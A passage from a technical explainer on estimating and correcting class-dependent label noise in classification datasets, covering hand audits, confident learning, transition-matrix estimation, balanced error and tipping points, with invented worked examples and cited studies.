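| 3 of 30 | 10% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 30 of 300 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

Small samples are enough to find the worst labels. Based on Oakden-Rayner's sample of 50 chest X-rays per label, between 74% and 93% of "emphysema" labels are wrong, compared with between 2% and 16% of "hernia" labels.

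Samples of 30 examples per label are too small to rank the labels that are neither clearly clean nor clearly noisy. If 100 labels all had a true error rate of 10% and a checker took 30 examples of each, about four labels would show no errors by chance and about seven would show 20% or more. The labels with the highest error rates in a first sample therefore tend to have somewhat lower true rates, and it is worth drawing a second sample from them before paying for a full relabelling.

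### Turning an audit into flip rates

An audit by label gives wrong-label shares. To get flip rates, one scales the results for each label up to the number of examples that carry it, and then adds them up by true class. The table shows this for an invented clothing shop with 10,000 photographs, of which a checker has examined 200 per label:

| Label | Photos with this label | Truly jackets | Truly windbreakers | Truly dresses |
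|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | 6,000 | 170 → 5,100 | 28 → 840 | 2 → 60 |
| windbreaker | 1,000 | 20 → 100 | 180 → 900 | 0 |
| dress | 3,000 | 4 → 60 | 0 | 196 → 2,940 |
| Estimated true total | 10,000 | 5,260 | 1,740 | 3,000 |

The wrong-label shares are 15% for "jacket", 10% for "windbreaker" and 2% for "dress". The flip rates are 3% for jackets, 48% for windbreakers and 2% for dresses. So the "windbreaker" label is correct more often than the "jacket" label, yet nearly half of the windbreakers are mislabelled. The overall noise rate is 10.6%, which is higher than the 9% average of the three wrong-label shares because most photographs are labelled "jacket", the label with the highest share.

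The flip rate of a rare class is much harder to measure, because its mislabelled members are scattered among the many examples with a common label. Of the 10,000 scans, 9,712 are labelled healthy, and only 10 of those are diseased. A checker who examines 100 of the 9,712 will probably find no errors. The estimated flip rate is then zero, but the sample is also compatible with an error share of up to 3.7%, or about 360 missed cases. Since only about 90 diseased scans are correctly labelled, the flip rate could be as high as 80%, although the true rate is 10%.

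Researchers can learn more by examining the scans labelled "healthy" that a trained model rates most likely to be diseased. Those scans are not a random sample, so the errors among them give a minimum number of missed cases but not an error rate.

### Confident learning

Confident learning fills in the same kind of table without anyone checking labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe the method in *Confident Learning*, and their free package, cleanlab, implements it. The method needs each example's observed label and its predicted class probabilities from a classifier, which can be of any type and is trained on the noisy labels.

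First, each prediction must come from a model that has not trained on that example. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has predictions. Once a model has memorised its training labels, its predictions for those examples are of little use. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on several noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and counted how often the prediction differed from the label. After two passes through the data, the share that differed was close to the true noise rate (39.5% against 39.4% in one case). After 40 passes it was below 2% in every version, though between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong.

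The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average self-confidence of the examples with that label. Self-confidence is the probability the model gives to an example's own label. The threshold for "jacket" is the average predicted probability of "jacket" over all photographs labelled "jacket".

Next, the method estimates each example's true class by picking the class whose predicted probability reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, it picks the most probable one. If none does, it leaves the example out.

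Suppose the thresholds in the invented shop are 0.82 for "jacket", 0.45 for "windbreaker" and 0.93 for "dress". A photograph labelled "jacket" gets probabilities of 0.52 for jacket, 0.46 for windbreaker and 0.02 for dress. Jacket has the highest probability, but 0.52 is low for a jacket, while 0.46 is typical of photographs labelled "windbreaker", so the method counts the photograph as a windbreaker labelled "jacket". It would not count a photograph with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, because none of them reaches its threshold.

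Suppose that the counts, which are also invented, come out like this:

| Label | Photos with this label | Counted as jacket | Counted as windbreaker | Counted as dress | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | 6,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 |
| windbreaker | 1,000 | 160 | 640 | 0 | 200 |
| dress | 3,000 | 25 | 0 | 2,475 | 500 |

The counts in each row add up to fewer photographs than carry the label, so the method scales each row up to the right total. The "jacket" row holds 5,000 counted photographs and needs 6,000, so the method multiplies it by 1.2. The other rows need factors of 1.25 and 1.2:

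| Label | Jacket | Windbreaker | Dress | Wrong-label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | 5,400 | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| windbreaker | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20% |
| dress | 30 | 0 | 2,970 | 1% |
| Estimated true total | 5,630 | 1,340 | 3,030 | |
| Flip rate | 4.1% | 40.3% | 2.0% | |

Dividing every entry by 10,000 gives the estimated joint distribution of observed and true labels, from which all the other rates can be calculated. Northcutt and colleagues also put the observed label in the rows, so their transition matrix is the transpose of the T in the first section. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls the number of errors in a row the error budget of that label, which is 600 for "jacket".

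The scaling step assumes that the uncounted photographs contain the same share of errors as the counted ones. This is doubtful, because the model was unsure about the uncounted photographs, and people probably mislabel those most often. If these were real data, this could explain why the flip rate for windbreakers is 40% here but 48% in the hand audit.

### When confident learning gets the right answer

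Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the method finds every label error and estimates the joint distribution correctly up to rounding. The noise must be class-dependent. Each label must be more likely for true members of its class than for members of any other class. The predictions must be good enough that each probability falls on the correct side of its threshold and no example exceeds the thresholds of two classes. The probabilities can otherwise be quite inaccurate. For instance, if a model is overconfident about one class, the threshold for that class rises too.

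The condition on the labels differs from diagonal dominance and can hold even when most of a class is mislabelled. Suppose the classes are of equal size and have the first section's flip rates of 60% for positives and 10% for negatives. A model that has learned the noisy labels perfectly gives every true positive a probability of 0.4 for "positive" and 0.6 for "negative", so picking the more probable class would call them all negative. Among examples labelled "positive", 80% are true positives, so the threshold for "positive" is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The threshold for "negative" is 0.78. A true positive reaches the first threshold but not the second, so confident learning correctly counts it as positive.

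Real models are further from these conditions. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise of varying sparsity, the share of possible confusions between classes that never occur. Ten classes allow 90 possible confusions. At a sparsity of 0.6, 54 of them never occur and the wrong labels all fall among the other 36, which makes the noise more like the structured noise of real datasets.

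At noise rates of 20% and 40%, the typical error in an entry of the joint distribution was 0.004. As each class makes up a tenth of the data, this is an error of about 4 percentage points in the rate at which one class flips to another. At 40% noise, the average confusion between two classes has a joint probability of 0.0044, so the method can't reliably measure small confusions. But in the sparse case, six confusions with joint probabilities over 0.03 each accounted for more than half of the noise, and the method can measure these well.

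The list of suspected errors was less accurate. With 20% noise, the default version found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, but only 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% noise, it found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 77% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

Li and colleagues point out that the number of flagged labels divided by the number of wrong labels equals the share of wrong labels found (the recall) divided by the share of flags that are correct (the precision). In the tests at 20% noise this ratio is about 1.3, so counting the flags would put the noise rate at about 25%. Li and colleagues' own experiments used a stronger, pretrained network. Averaged over 11 kinds of noise, the number of labels that confident learning flagged was 93% of the number that were wrong. Its flags were correct 85% of the time, so it found only about four in five wrong labels.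 An estimate of the overall noise rate can thus be nearly right because missed errors and false alarms cancel out, though they may not cancel within each class.

Confident learning also flags some labels in clean data. When Li and colleagues ran it on the original labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it flagged 0.3% and 4.6% of them. A dataset with many similar classes can therefore appear to have a few per cent of label noise when it has hardly any.

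Northcutt and colleagues also retrained a network after removing the flagged examples. With 40% noise, its test accuracy was 86.7% at a sparsity of 0 and 86.9% at a sparsity of 0.6. Several other methods did worse on sparse noise. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, fell from 76.1% to 59.8%. These results are indirect evidence that the estimated error counts were good enough to use.

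### What it found in ImageNet

Nobody knows the true label of every image in ImageNet's training set, so the results there are harder to judge. These are some of the largest counts of apparent errors that Northcutt and colleagues report:

| Label | Presumed true class | Images |
|---|---|---|
| projectile | missile | 645 |
| tub | bathtub | 539 |
| missile | projectile | 433 |
| maillot | maillot | 417 |
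| corn | ear | 410 |

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class on average, so the method flags about half of the images labelled "projectile" as possibly showing missiles. But a missile is a projectile, a bathtub is a tub, and an ear of corn is both corn and an ear. ImageNet's makers also accidentally included the class "maillot", a type of swimsuit, twice. Relabelling by better annotators would not fix these cases, because the fault is in the list of classes.

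High counts between two classes mean that a model trained on the labels can't tell the classes apart, and someone has to look at the images to find out why. Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet images and found that 58% had a problem, which could be a wrong label, overlapping classes, or several objects in one picture.

### Estimating the transition matrix from anchor points

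Loss correction needs the full matrix T, which researchers usually estimate from anchor points, examples that almost certainly belong to one class, such as a sharp photograph of a truck. As the first section explained, a network that has perfectly learned the noisy labels gives such a photograph the probabilities in the truck row of T. Patrini and colleagues therefore train a network on the noisy labels and, for each class, find the example to which it gives the highest probability of that class. They use the network's probabilities for this example as that class's row of T.

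Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as *Dual T* (2020) notes, noisy data alone don't determine T. Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for automobile. The picture may clearly show a truck, in a dataset where 40% of trucks are labelled as automobiles. It's also possible that all the labels are correct and the picture is so unclear that it has only a 60% chance of showing a truck. Knowing that the picture is an anchor point rules out the second explanation.

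If the chosen example isn't a true anchor point, the estimate is wrong even if the network is perfect. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) shows that the procedure then yields T multiplied by a matrix describing how uncertain the chosen examples are. Suppose 40% of trucks are mislabelled as automobiles, no automobiles are mislabelled, and the best available truck picture has a 10% chance of showing an automobile. The network gives that picture a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 for automobile, so the estimated flip rate for trucks is 46% instead of 40%.

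Overconfident networks cause the opposite error. If the network gives the best truck picture a probability of 0.95 for truck, the estimated flip rate is 5%, however many trucks are mislabelled. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), networks are much more overconfident when estimating the probabilities of noisy labels than those of clean ones. The procedure depends on these noisy-label probabilities, and it estimates each row of the transition matrix from a single example.

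### Estimating it without anchor points

Other methods replace anchor points with weaker assumptions. With class-dependent noise, the noisy-label probabilities of any example are a weighted average of the rows of T. If each example is plotted by these probabilities, all examples lie inside a shape whose corners are the rows of T, and anchor points lie exactly at the corners. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) looks for the smallest such shape that fits the data. This can recover the corners even when no example lies on them, if the examples are spread widely enough.

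*Beyond Images* (2022) describes another approach, which assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class. Their labels can then be treated as three independent labels for one image, and how often they agree is enough to determine T uniquely. For example, in a dataset of trucks and automobiles where 30% of the labels are "truck", all three labels will be "truck" 30% of the time if there is no noise. If instead half of the images are trucks, 40% of those are mislabelled and no automobiles are, all three will be "truck" only 0.5 × 0.6³, or 10.8%, of the time. But the assumption is weakest for classes that look alike, which have the most structured noise, because a truck's nearest neighbours may include automobiles.

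*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, published in September 2026, relaxes the anchor-point idea by using a group of examples instead of a single one. For each class, the method splits the noisy data in two. For the class "truck", it trains a model on one half to separate examples labelled "truck" from all others. On the other half, it accepts the examples that the model scores highest, setting the cut-off so that the largest possible share of them are labelled "truck" while the group stays above a minimum size. The "truck" row of T is the share of each label in the accepted group. If 60% of those examples are labelled "truck" and 40% "automobile", the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4. The model only has to rank examples well, so its probabilities needn't be accurate.

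The method comes with a limit on how wrong it can be for a given amount of data, which its authors believe is the first for any estimate of T. For a fixed rule that accepts N examples, with K classes, every entry in the row is, with probability 1 − δ, within

C × (R + E) + √(2 ln(K/δ) / N)

of its true value. R is the smallest share of accepted examples that could truly belong to another class, and E measures how far the rule falls short of the best possible one. C is 2 divided by a margin, which is the probability that a true member of the class gets its label minus the highest probability that a member of another class gets it.

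Noise rates are hard to measure for classes that swap labels, because the margin is small. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and 40% of dogs are labelled "cat", the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so C is 10. If 2% of the accepted cats are really dogs, the estimates could then shift by up to 20 percentage points. If 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and no other class is ever labelled "truck", the margin is 0.6, and the same 2% contamination could shift the estimates by up to 7 points.

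The second term is also large for realistic amounts of data. For a rule fixed in advance, with ten classes, 250 accepted examples and 95% confidence, it comes to 21 percentage points. When the method uses the same data to choose the cut-off and to count the labels, as described above, the proved limit is far looser. With 25,000 examples in the second half, it drops below 100 percentage points only when the group exceeds about 18,900 examples, which is more than any class of CIFAR-10 contains. A variant that trains a separate model for each of several penalties for rejecting examples has a much tighter limit, similar to the one for a rule fixed in advance.

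The theory is therefore more useful for showing that the error shrinks with more data than for putting error bars on a particular estimate. In the experiments on images of letters and handwritten digits, the error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

### Where the estimates fail

Rare classes are a problem for every method above. Confident learning sets the threshold for a rare label from few examples, and some of those are mislabelled members of common classes. The selective method draws its accepted group from a small class, so it must either accept very few examples or include some that don't belong. The method's paper lists class imbalance as a weakness, along with the need to train at least one model per class.

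Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on unequal classes, using Amazon reviews of which 79% had five stars, 12% had three and 9% had one. Removing the reviews it flagged raised test accuracy from 84.4% to about 90%. That accuracy mostly reflects five-star reviews, though, and doesn't show whether the estimated noise rate for one-star reviews was right.

Poor calibration is another cause of failure. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, for example if it is correct on 80% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The anchor-point method needs a model that is well calibrated to the noisy labels, while confident learning depends less on calibration. Even so, *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating the model first helps find wrong labels.

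Most methods fail when noise is very high, partly because a model trained on the noisy labels predicts poorly and partly because the wrong labels of some classes begin to outnumber the right ones. At 70% noise, networks trained after cleaning with the default version of confident learning reached only 32% to 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Counting how often the labels of an image's ten nearest neighbours disagree with its own fails at lower noise rates. Li and colleagues found that this method gave an estimate of 85% when the true noise rate was 58%, even early in training.

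Errors between similar classes are the easiest to miss. Li and colleagues propose a check for models that have memorised their labels. It compares which parts of the network an image would change under its current label and under the most similar other class, and flags the image if the other class fits better. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels switched to a random species but only 49% of those switched to a related one. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors between groups of classes and 28% of those within a group. Nearly every image it flags is mislabelled, so its count is a lower bound on the number of errors, but the bound is loosest for the pairs of classes that people confuse most.

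A model also can't detect errors that nearly all annotators made. Most of ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" images show domestic ferrets, so a network trained on them would learn to apply that label to domestic ferrets, and its predictions would agree with the wrong labels. Only an expert would notice the error, so it is worth having one check a few of the examples that a model marks as correctly labelled.

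A statistical test may be enough if the question is only whether noise rates differ between classes. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) presents one based on logistic regression, which compares uniform noise with noise that differs between classes. The test becomes more sensitive with more training data, more anchor points and larger differences between the rates.

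### Testing whether noise depends only on the class

The methods for estimating T assume class-dependent noise. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to test this assumption without knowing the true label of every image.

If the noise depends only on the class, then an image contains no information about its observed label beyond its true class. Even a perfect classifier can do no better than predict the most common observed label for each class. With the structured matrix from the first section, that prediction matches the noisy label for 60% of trucks, cats and dogs and for all automobiles, or 70% of the time on average. Any classifier must therefore disagree with at least 30% of new noisy labels. In general, the lowest possible error is 1 minus the largest entry in each row of T, averaged over the classes and weighted by their size. If a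 network does much better than this on held-out noisy labels, the noise can't depend only on the class.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M. They trained a network on 500,000 images and tested it on the noisy labels of the rest. If the noise were class-dependent, the lowest possible error would be 38.17%, calculated from a subset with corrected labels. The network's error was only 16.05%, and the probability of a gap this large under class-dependent noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The network had evidently learned which images get which wrong labels.

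That probability is calculated as if the estimated T were exact, so it overstates the certainty, although T would have to be very wrong to explain a gap of 22 points. Duplicate images could account for part of the gap. If several shops use the same photograph and description, a network can memorise a wrong label from one copy and predict it for another copy that has the same wrong label. Such copies can be common. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test documents in RVL-CDIP had a near-duplicate in the training set.

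Wei and colleagues reached the same conclusion for CIFAR-10N using its true labels. They grouped the images of each class into five clusters by similarity and compared the flip rates between clusters, both for the human labels and for artificial noise with the same T that did not depend on the image. The flip rates varied much more between clusters for the human labels, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the noise depends only on the class (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

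### What a class's rate means when its examples differ

Noise rates can differ as much between groups of similar images as between classes. In *Learning with Non-Uniform Label Noise*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues calculated local noise rates among similar images in the Worst label set of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of all labels are wrong. The rates ranged from about 25% to 70%, and two clusters they examined more closely had rates of 21.1% and 60.8%.

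When several people or models have labelled each example, one can measure how much the noise varies within classes. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, use the mean squared distance between each example's distribution of labels and the average distribution for its class, which is zero if the noise depends only on the class. They blurred or otherwise degraded CIFAR-10 images and had four models label them, and the measure was above zero in all 45 settings. A higher noise rate did not always give a higher value. Heavily pixelated images had 58% wrong labels and a value of 0.219, while images blurred as if by frosted glass had 65% and 0.191. This happens because the models make similar mistakes on all the images once the images are degraded enough.

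Two datasets can therefore have the same T and differ in difficulty. When Wei and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the Worst labels, its test accuracy was 9 points lower than with artificial class-dependent noise that had the same T. For CIFAR-100N the gap was only 1.2 points.

Variation within classes also biases the estimates of T. The anchor-point and selective methods estimate the rates from the examples that a model classifies most confidently, which annotators probably mislabel less often than the rest of the class. The estimated flip rates will then be too low for the class as a whole.

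A hand audit avoids this problem because the share of wrong labels in a random sample of examples with a given label estimates the share among all examples with that label, whatever caused the errors. Converting these shares to flip rates only requires counting. The rates still show how many wrong labels a class has, which classes they come from and where relabelling would correct the most errors, but they don't give the probability that a particular example is mislabelled.

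If a label covers clearly different kinds of example, the checker can sample each kind separately. In ChestXray14, for instance, the "pneumothorax" labels were much less reliable on images without a chest drain. A diagnostic tool would most need to recognise these untreated cases, but a sample of 50 images contained only about ten of them.

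## What unequal noise does to a classifier trained without any remedy

A classifier trained on noisy labels learns to predict the label an annotator would give, which isn't always the true class. With uniform noise and plenty of data, the two usually lead to the same prediction. With unequal noise the predictions can differ, and the classifier then predicts the most mislabelled classes too rarely.

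### The cut between two classes moves

Suppose there are two classes of scan, diseased (positive) and healthy (negative). Annotators label a share a of the diseased scans "healthy" and a share b of the healthy scans "diseased", so a and b are the two flip rates. Now take a group of scans that look alike, of which a fraction p are truly diseased. The fraction of the group labelled "diseased" is

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b.

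A classifier that has learned the noisy labels well gives these scans the probability q and predicts disease when q is above 0.5. This happens when the true probability p is above (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b). With a = b = 0.2, that threshold is 0.3/0.6, which is still 0.5. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, it is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. A scan with a 70% chance of showing disease then gets q = 0.435, so the classifier predicts that it is healthy.

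Moving the cut on q to (1 − a + b)/2, the value that corresponds to p = 0.5, undoes the shift. For a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, the new cut is 0.325.

| Flip rate of positives (a) | Flip rate of negatives (b) | Where a cut at 0.5 on q falls on the true probability | Cut on q that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.4 |
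| 40% | 5% | 0.818 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.33 | 0.25 |

In the last row the classifier never predicts disease, because no scan can have a probability of 1.33. The repaired cut still works there, because a and b add up to less than 1.

The shift makes the classifier miss more positives. Suppose half the scans are diseased, and a single measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in each class, with the centres two standard deviations apart. The best cut misses 16% of the diseased scans and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy ones. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, the cut learned without any remedy misses 40% and wrongly flags 4%. The overall error rises from 16% to 22%, and nearly all of the errors are missed diseased scans.

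The repaired cut depends only on the difference between a and b, so estimates of 0.45 and 0.10 would also put it at 0.325. Rough estimates of the two rates may therefore be good enough, as Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Because q, a and b are estimates, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* adds a safety margin on each side of the cut and treats the examples inside the margin as undecided.

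Menon and colleagues tested the repaired cut on two-class datasets, using a small network trained only on noisy labels. They flipped 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, and estimated both rates from the network's highest and lowest probabilities. On a dataset of spam emails, the error on clean test data was 6.5% without noise, 10.8% with the estimated rates and 10.3% with the true rates. On handwritten digits, the error rose from 3.6% to 4.1% with either set of rates. Most of the remaining increase in error therefore comes from information lost to the noise, which moving the cut can't restore.

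### Why balanced error keeps the same best classifier

The balanced error of a two-class classifier is the average of the share of positives it misses and the share of negatives it wrongly flags. A classifier that always predicts "healthy" has a balanced error of 50%, no matter how rare the disease is.

Balanced error is lowest when the threshold is the share of positives in the data instead of one half. If 10% of scans are diseased, the best threshold on the true probability p is 0.1. With noisy labels, the corresponding threshold on q is the share of scans labelled "diseased". The formula for q also gives this share, so with a = 0.40 and b = 0.05 it is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.105. A threshold of 0.105 on q is equivalent to 0.1 on p, and one can set it without knowing a or b by counting the "diseased" labels in the data.

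Menon and colleagues prove a more general result, which holds for every classifier:

noisy balanced error = (1 − α − β) × clean balanced error + (α + β)/2.

Here α is the share of "diseased" labels that are wrong and β the share of "healthy" labels that are wrong, not the rates at which true labels flip. Among scans labelled "diseased", a share 1 − α are diseased and the rest are healthy, so the classifier's miss rate on them is (1 − α) times its true miss rate, plus α times the share of healthy scans it correctly calls healthy. The same reasoning applies to scans labelled "healthy", and averaging the two error rates gives the formula. As long as α + β is below 1, the classifier with the lowest noisy balanced error also has the lowest clean balanced error.

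In the bell-curve example, 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy scans produce 650 "diseased" labels, 50 of them wrong, and 1,350 "healthy" labels, 400 of them wrong. So α is 7.7% and β is 29.6%. Even a perfect classifier has a noisy balanced error of 18.7%. The two cuts compare as follows:

| Cut | Overall error, true labels | Overall error, noisy labels | Balanced error, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
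| Repaired, 0.325 on q | 15.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Untreated, 0.5 on q | 22.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |

The worse cut has lower overall error on the noisy labels, so ordinary training chooses it. Balanced error on the same labels ranks the two cuts correctly.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has the same property. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive a higher score than a random negative. Since q always rises with p, the noise doesn't change the best ranking of the scans. Menon and colleagues show that the formula above also holds with AUC in place of balanced error. In the example, a true AUC of 0.92 would appear as 0.76.

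Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is, up to rescaling, the only weighted sum of the two error rates whose noisy and clean values are related by a straight line for every α, β and class size. The classifier that minimizes overall error stays the same under noise only in special cases, such as equal flip rates.

### What balanced error does not fix

Balanced error may not be what a project needs to minimise. By that measure, if 100 of 10,000 scans are diseased, one missed disease counts as much as 99 false alarms. A hospital that wants the fewest mistakes overall, or that weighs false alarms differently, needs a different threshold. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) explain in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* that overall error can't in general be minimised from noisy labels without knowing the noise and the class sizes.

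The noise also makes learning harder. In the first section's version of those scans, annotators missed 10% of the diseased scans and wrongly flagged 2% of the healthy ones, which made more than two thirds of the "diseased" labels wrong. The untreated cut hardly moves, from 0.5 to 0.545, because both flip rates are low. But α + β is 0.69, so a 10-point difference in true balanced error shrinks to about 3 points on the noisy labels and takes more data to detect.

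Another difficulty is that networks don't train on balanced error directly. They minimise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, and the straight-line relation need not hold for it. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that the noisy loss then contains an extra term, which is

½ × (β × average of S over true positives + α × average of S over true negatives),

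where S is the loss an example would have under its right label plus the loss it would have under the wrong one. If S is the same for every score, the extra term is a constant and does no harm. For two-class cross-entropy, S is 1.4 when the classifier is undecided and 3.0 when it gives one class a probability of 95%. The extra term therefore penalises confident scores, and with α = 7.7% and β = 29.6% it penalises them almost four times as heavily on diseased scans as on healthy ones.

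This matters mainly for models that are too simple to learn q accurately. Menon and colleagues prove that if a model trained with an ordinary loss does learn q, using the share of positive labels as the threshold gives close to the lowest balanced error. Simple models can fail even when the flip rates are equal. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes an example by Long and Servedio with three points in a plane. A straight line separates the classes perfectly, but training with any of the usual convex losses on uniformly noisy labels gives a classifier no better than guessing.

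The guarantee also fails with more than two classes. In the CIFAR-10 pattern with a flip probability of 0.4, two sevenths of the images labelled "automobile" are trucks, while every "frog" label is correct. Suppose a picture has a 55% chance of showing an automobile and a 45% chance of showing a frog. The classifier with the lowest noisy balanced error multiplies the automobile probability by five sevenths, giving 0.39 against 0.45 for frog, so it predicts frog.

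### Many classes: diagonal dominance

Gui and colleagues prove in two steps that label noise does not reduce an ideal network's accuracy if T is diagonally dominant, however many classes there are.

The first concerns a classifier's error rate on the noisy labels. If the classifier predicts class j for an image of true class i, its prediction matches the noisy label with probability Tᵢⱼ, the entry in row i and column j of the transition matrix. Under diagonal dominance the largest entry in row i is Tᵢᵢ, so the true class is the prediction most likely to match. This holds for every image, so a classifier that always predicts the true class has the lowest possible error rate on the noisy labels.

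The second concerns networks trained with cross-entropy. If a network assigns the image probability pₖ of being in class k, its expected loss is −Σ Tᵢₖ ln pₖ, summed over k. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss at the minimum must fall at the same rate when any of them increases. That rate is Tᵢₖ/pₖ, and since row i of T also adds up to 1, pₖ = Tᵢₖ. The network therefore predicts every class correctly if and only if the largest entry in each row of T is on the diagonal.

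The proof treats each row separately, so one bad row damages only its own class. In the human labels of CIFAR-100N, the most frequent label for streetcars, shrews and pine trees is wrong. If that noise depended only on the class, an ideal network would misclassify every image of those three classes and get the other 97 right.

The proofs assume class-dependent noise, unlimited data and one certain true label for every image.

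That last condition resolves the apparent contradiction between diagonal dominance and the shifted cut. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of T, so an ideal network should make no mistakes, yet the cut moves to 0.818. If every scan is certainly diseased or certainly healthy, p is always 1 or 0, and a cut at 0.818 separates the two as well as a cut at 0.5. The cut falls outside the range from 0 to 1 only when a flip rate exceeds one half, which is when diagonal dominance fails.

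The shift therefore does harm only where the classes overlap. The table gives the error for the same two bell curves and flip rates, with the centres at different distances:

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Positives missed, best cut | Positives missed, untreated cut | Overall error, best cut | Overall error, untreated cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 30.9% | 43.2% |
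| 2 | 15.9% | 40.2% | 15.9% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With more classes, the decision threshold can move even between classes that never exchange labels. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern, only 60% of cats keep the label "cat", and the rest are labelled "dog". If a picture could be a cat or a frog, an ideal network trained on these labels therefore calls it a cat only when the chance of a cat is above 62.5%. Between cats and dogs, which swap labels equally often, the threshold stays at 50%.

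Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, generalise this into an account of the harm done by ignoring the noise, including noise that depends on the example. They define a signal strength for each example, which with two classes is (q − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if that is negative. In the running case, a certainly healthy scan has a strength of 0.9 and a certainly diseased one 0.2. Scans with p between 0.5 and 0.818 have a strength of zero, because their more likely noisy label is the wrong one.

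Suppose a share ε of the examples have a strength of κ or less. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with no remedy, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels has an extra error of at most ε plus a term that is proportional to 1/κ and shrinks with more data. They also prove that no method using only noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. The repaired cut doesn't contradict this, because it also uses how much the flip rates differ and the fact that the noise depends only on the class.

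### Tipping points

How much noise a class can tolerate depends on how its wrong labels are distributed among the other classes. Suppose a class has flip rate ε and its wrong labels are spread evenly over s other classes. The true label then has probability 1 − ε and each wrong label has probability ε/s, so the true label is the most common as long as ε < s/(s + 1).

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen et al., 2022) calls this the tipping point. For uniform noise over c classes, s is c − 1 and the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If all the wrong labels go to one class, the tipping point is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

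Oyen and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by moving labels to the one, two or five most similar-looking classes, with the same flip rate for every class. These are the accuracies on clean test images after cleaning the data with confident learning:

| Wrong labels go to | Tipping point | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped | 80% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class | 50% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
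| 2 classes | 66.7% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 classes | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

Accuracy collapses once the noise passes the tipping point, even though these networks were trained with a remedy. Random guessing would give 10%, so an accuracy of 4.5% means the network has learned the wrong labels.

A single noise rate for the whole dataset can hide this collapse. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern, the five noisy classes reach their tipping point when only 25% of all labels are wrong.

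The tipping points are less exact when classes overlap. For class-dependent noise, the derivation by Oyen and colleagues assumes that, among the classes an example might belong to, each is mislabelled as each of the others at the same rate. This holds when cats and dogs are mislabelled as each other at equal rates. It fails when trucks are labelled "automobile" but automobiles keep their labels, and the decision boundary then moves at noise rates well below the tipping point.

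If the noise depends on the example, any amount of it may do harm, even below the tipping point. In tests on artificial data, Oyen and colleagues found that the most harmful noise flipped clear examples, far from any class boundary, to their next most likely class. Accuracy fell significantly when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Such flips give a whole region the same wrong label, and the network learns a new boundary around it. ImageNet's "kit fox" class includes young foxes of other species, which could have a similar effect because they are consistently mislabelled and many are probably easy to recognise as young foxes.

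### What limited data and memorisation add

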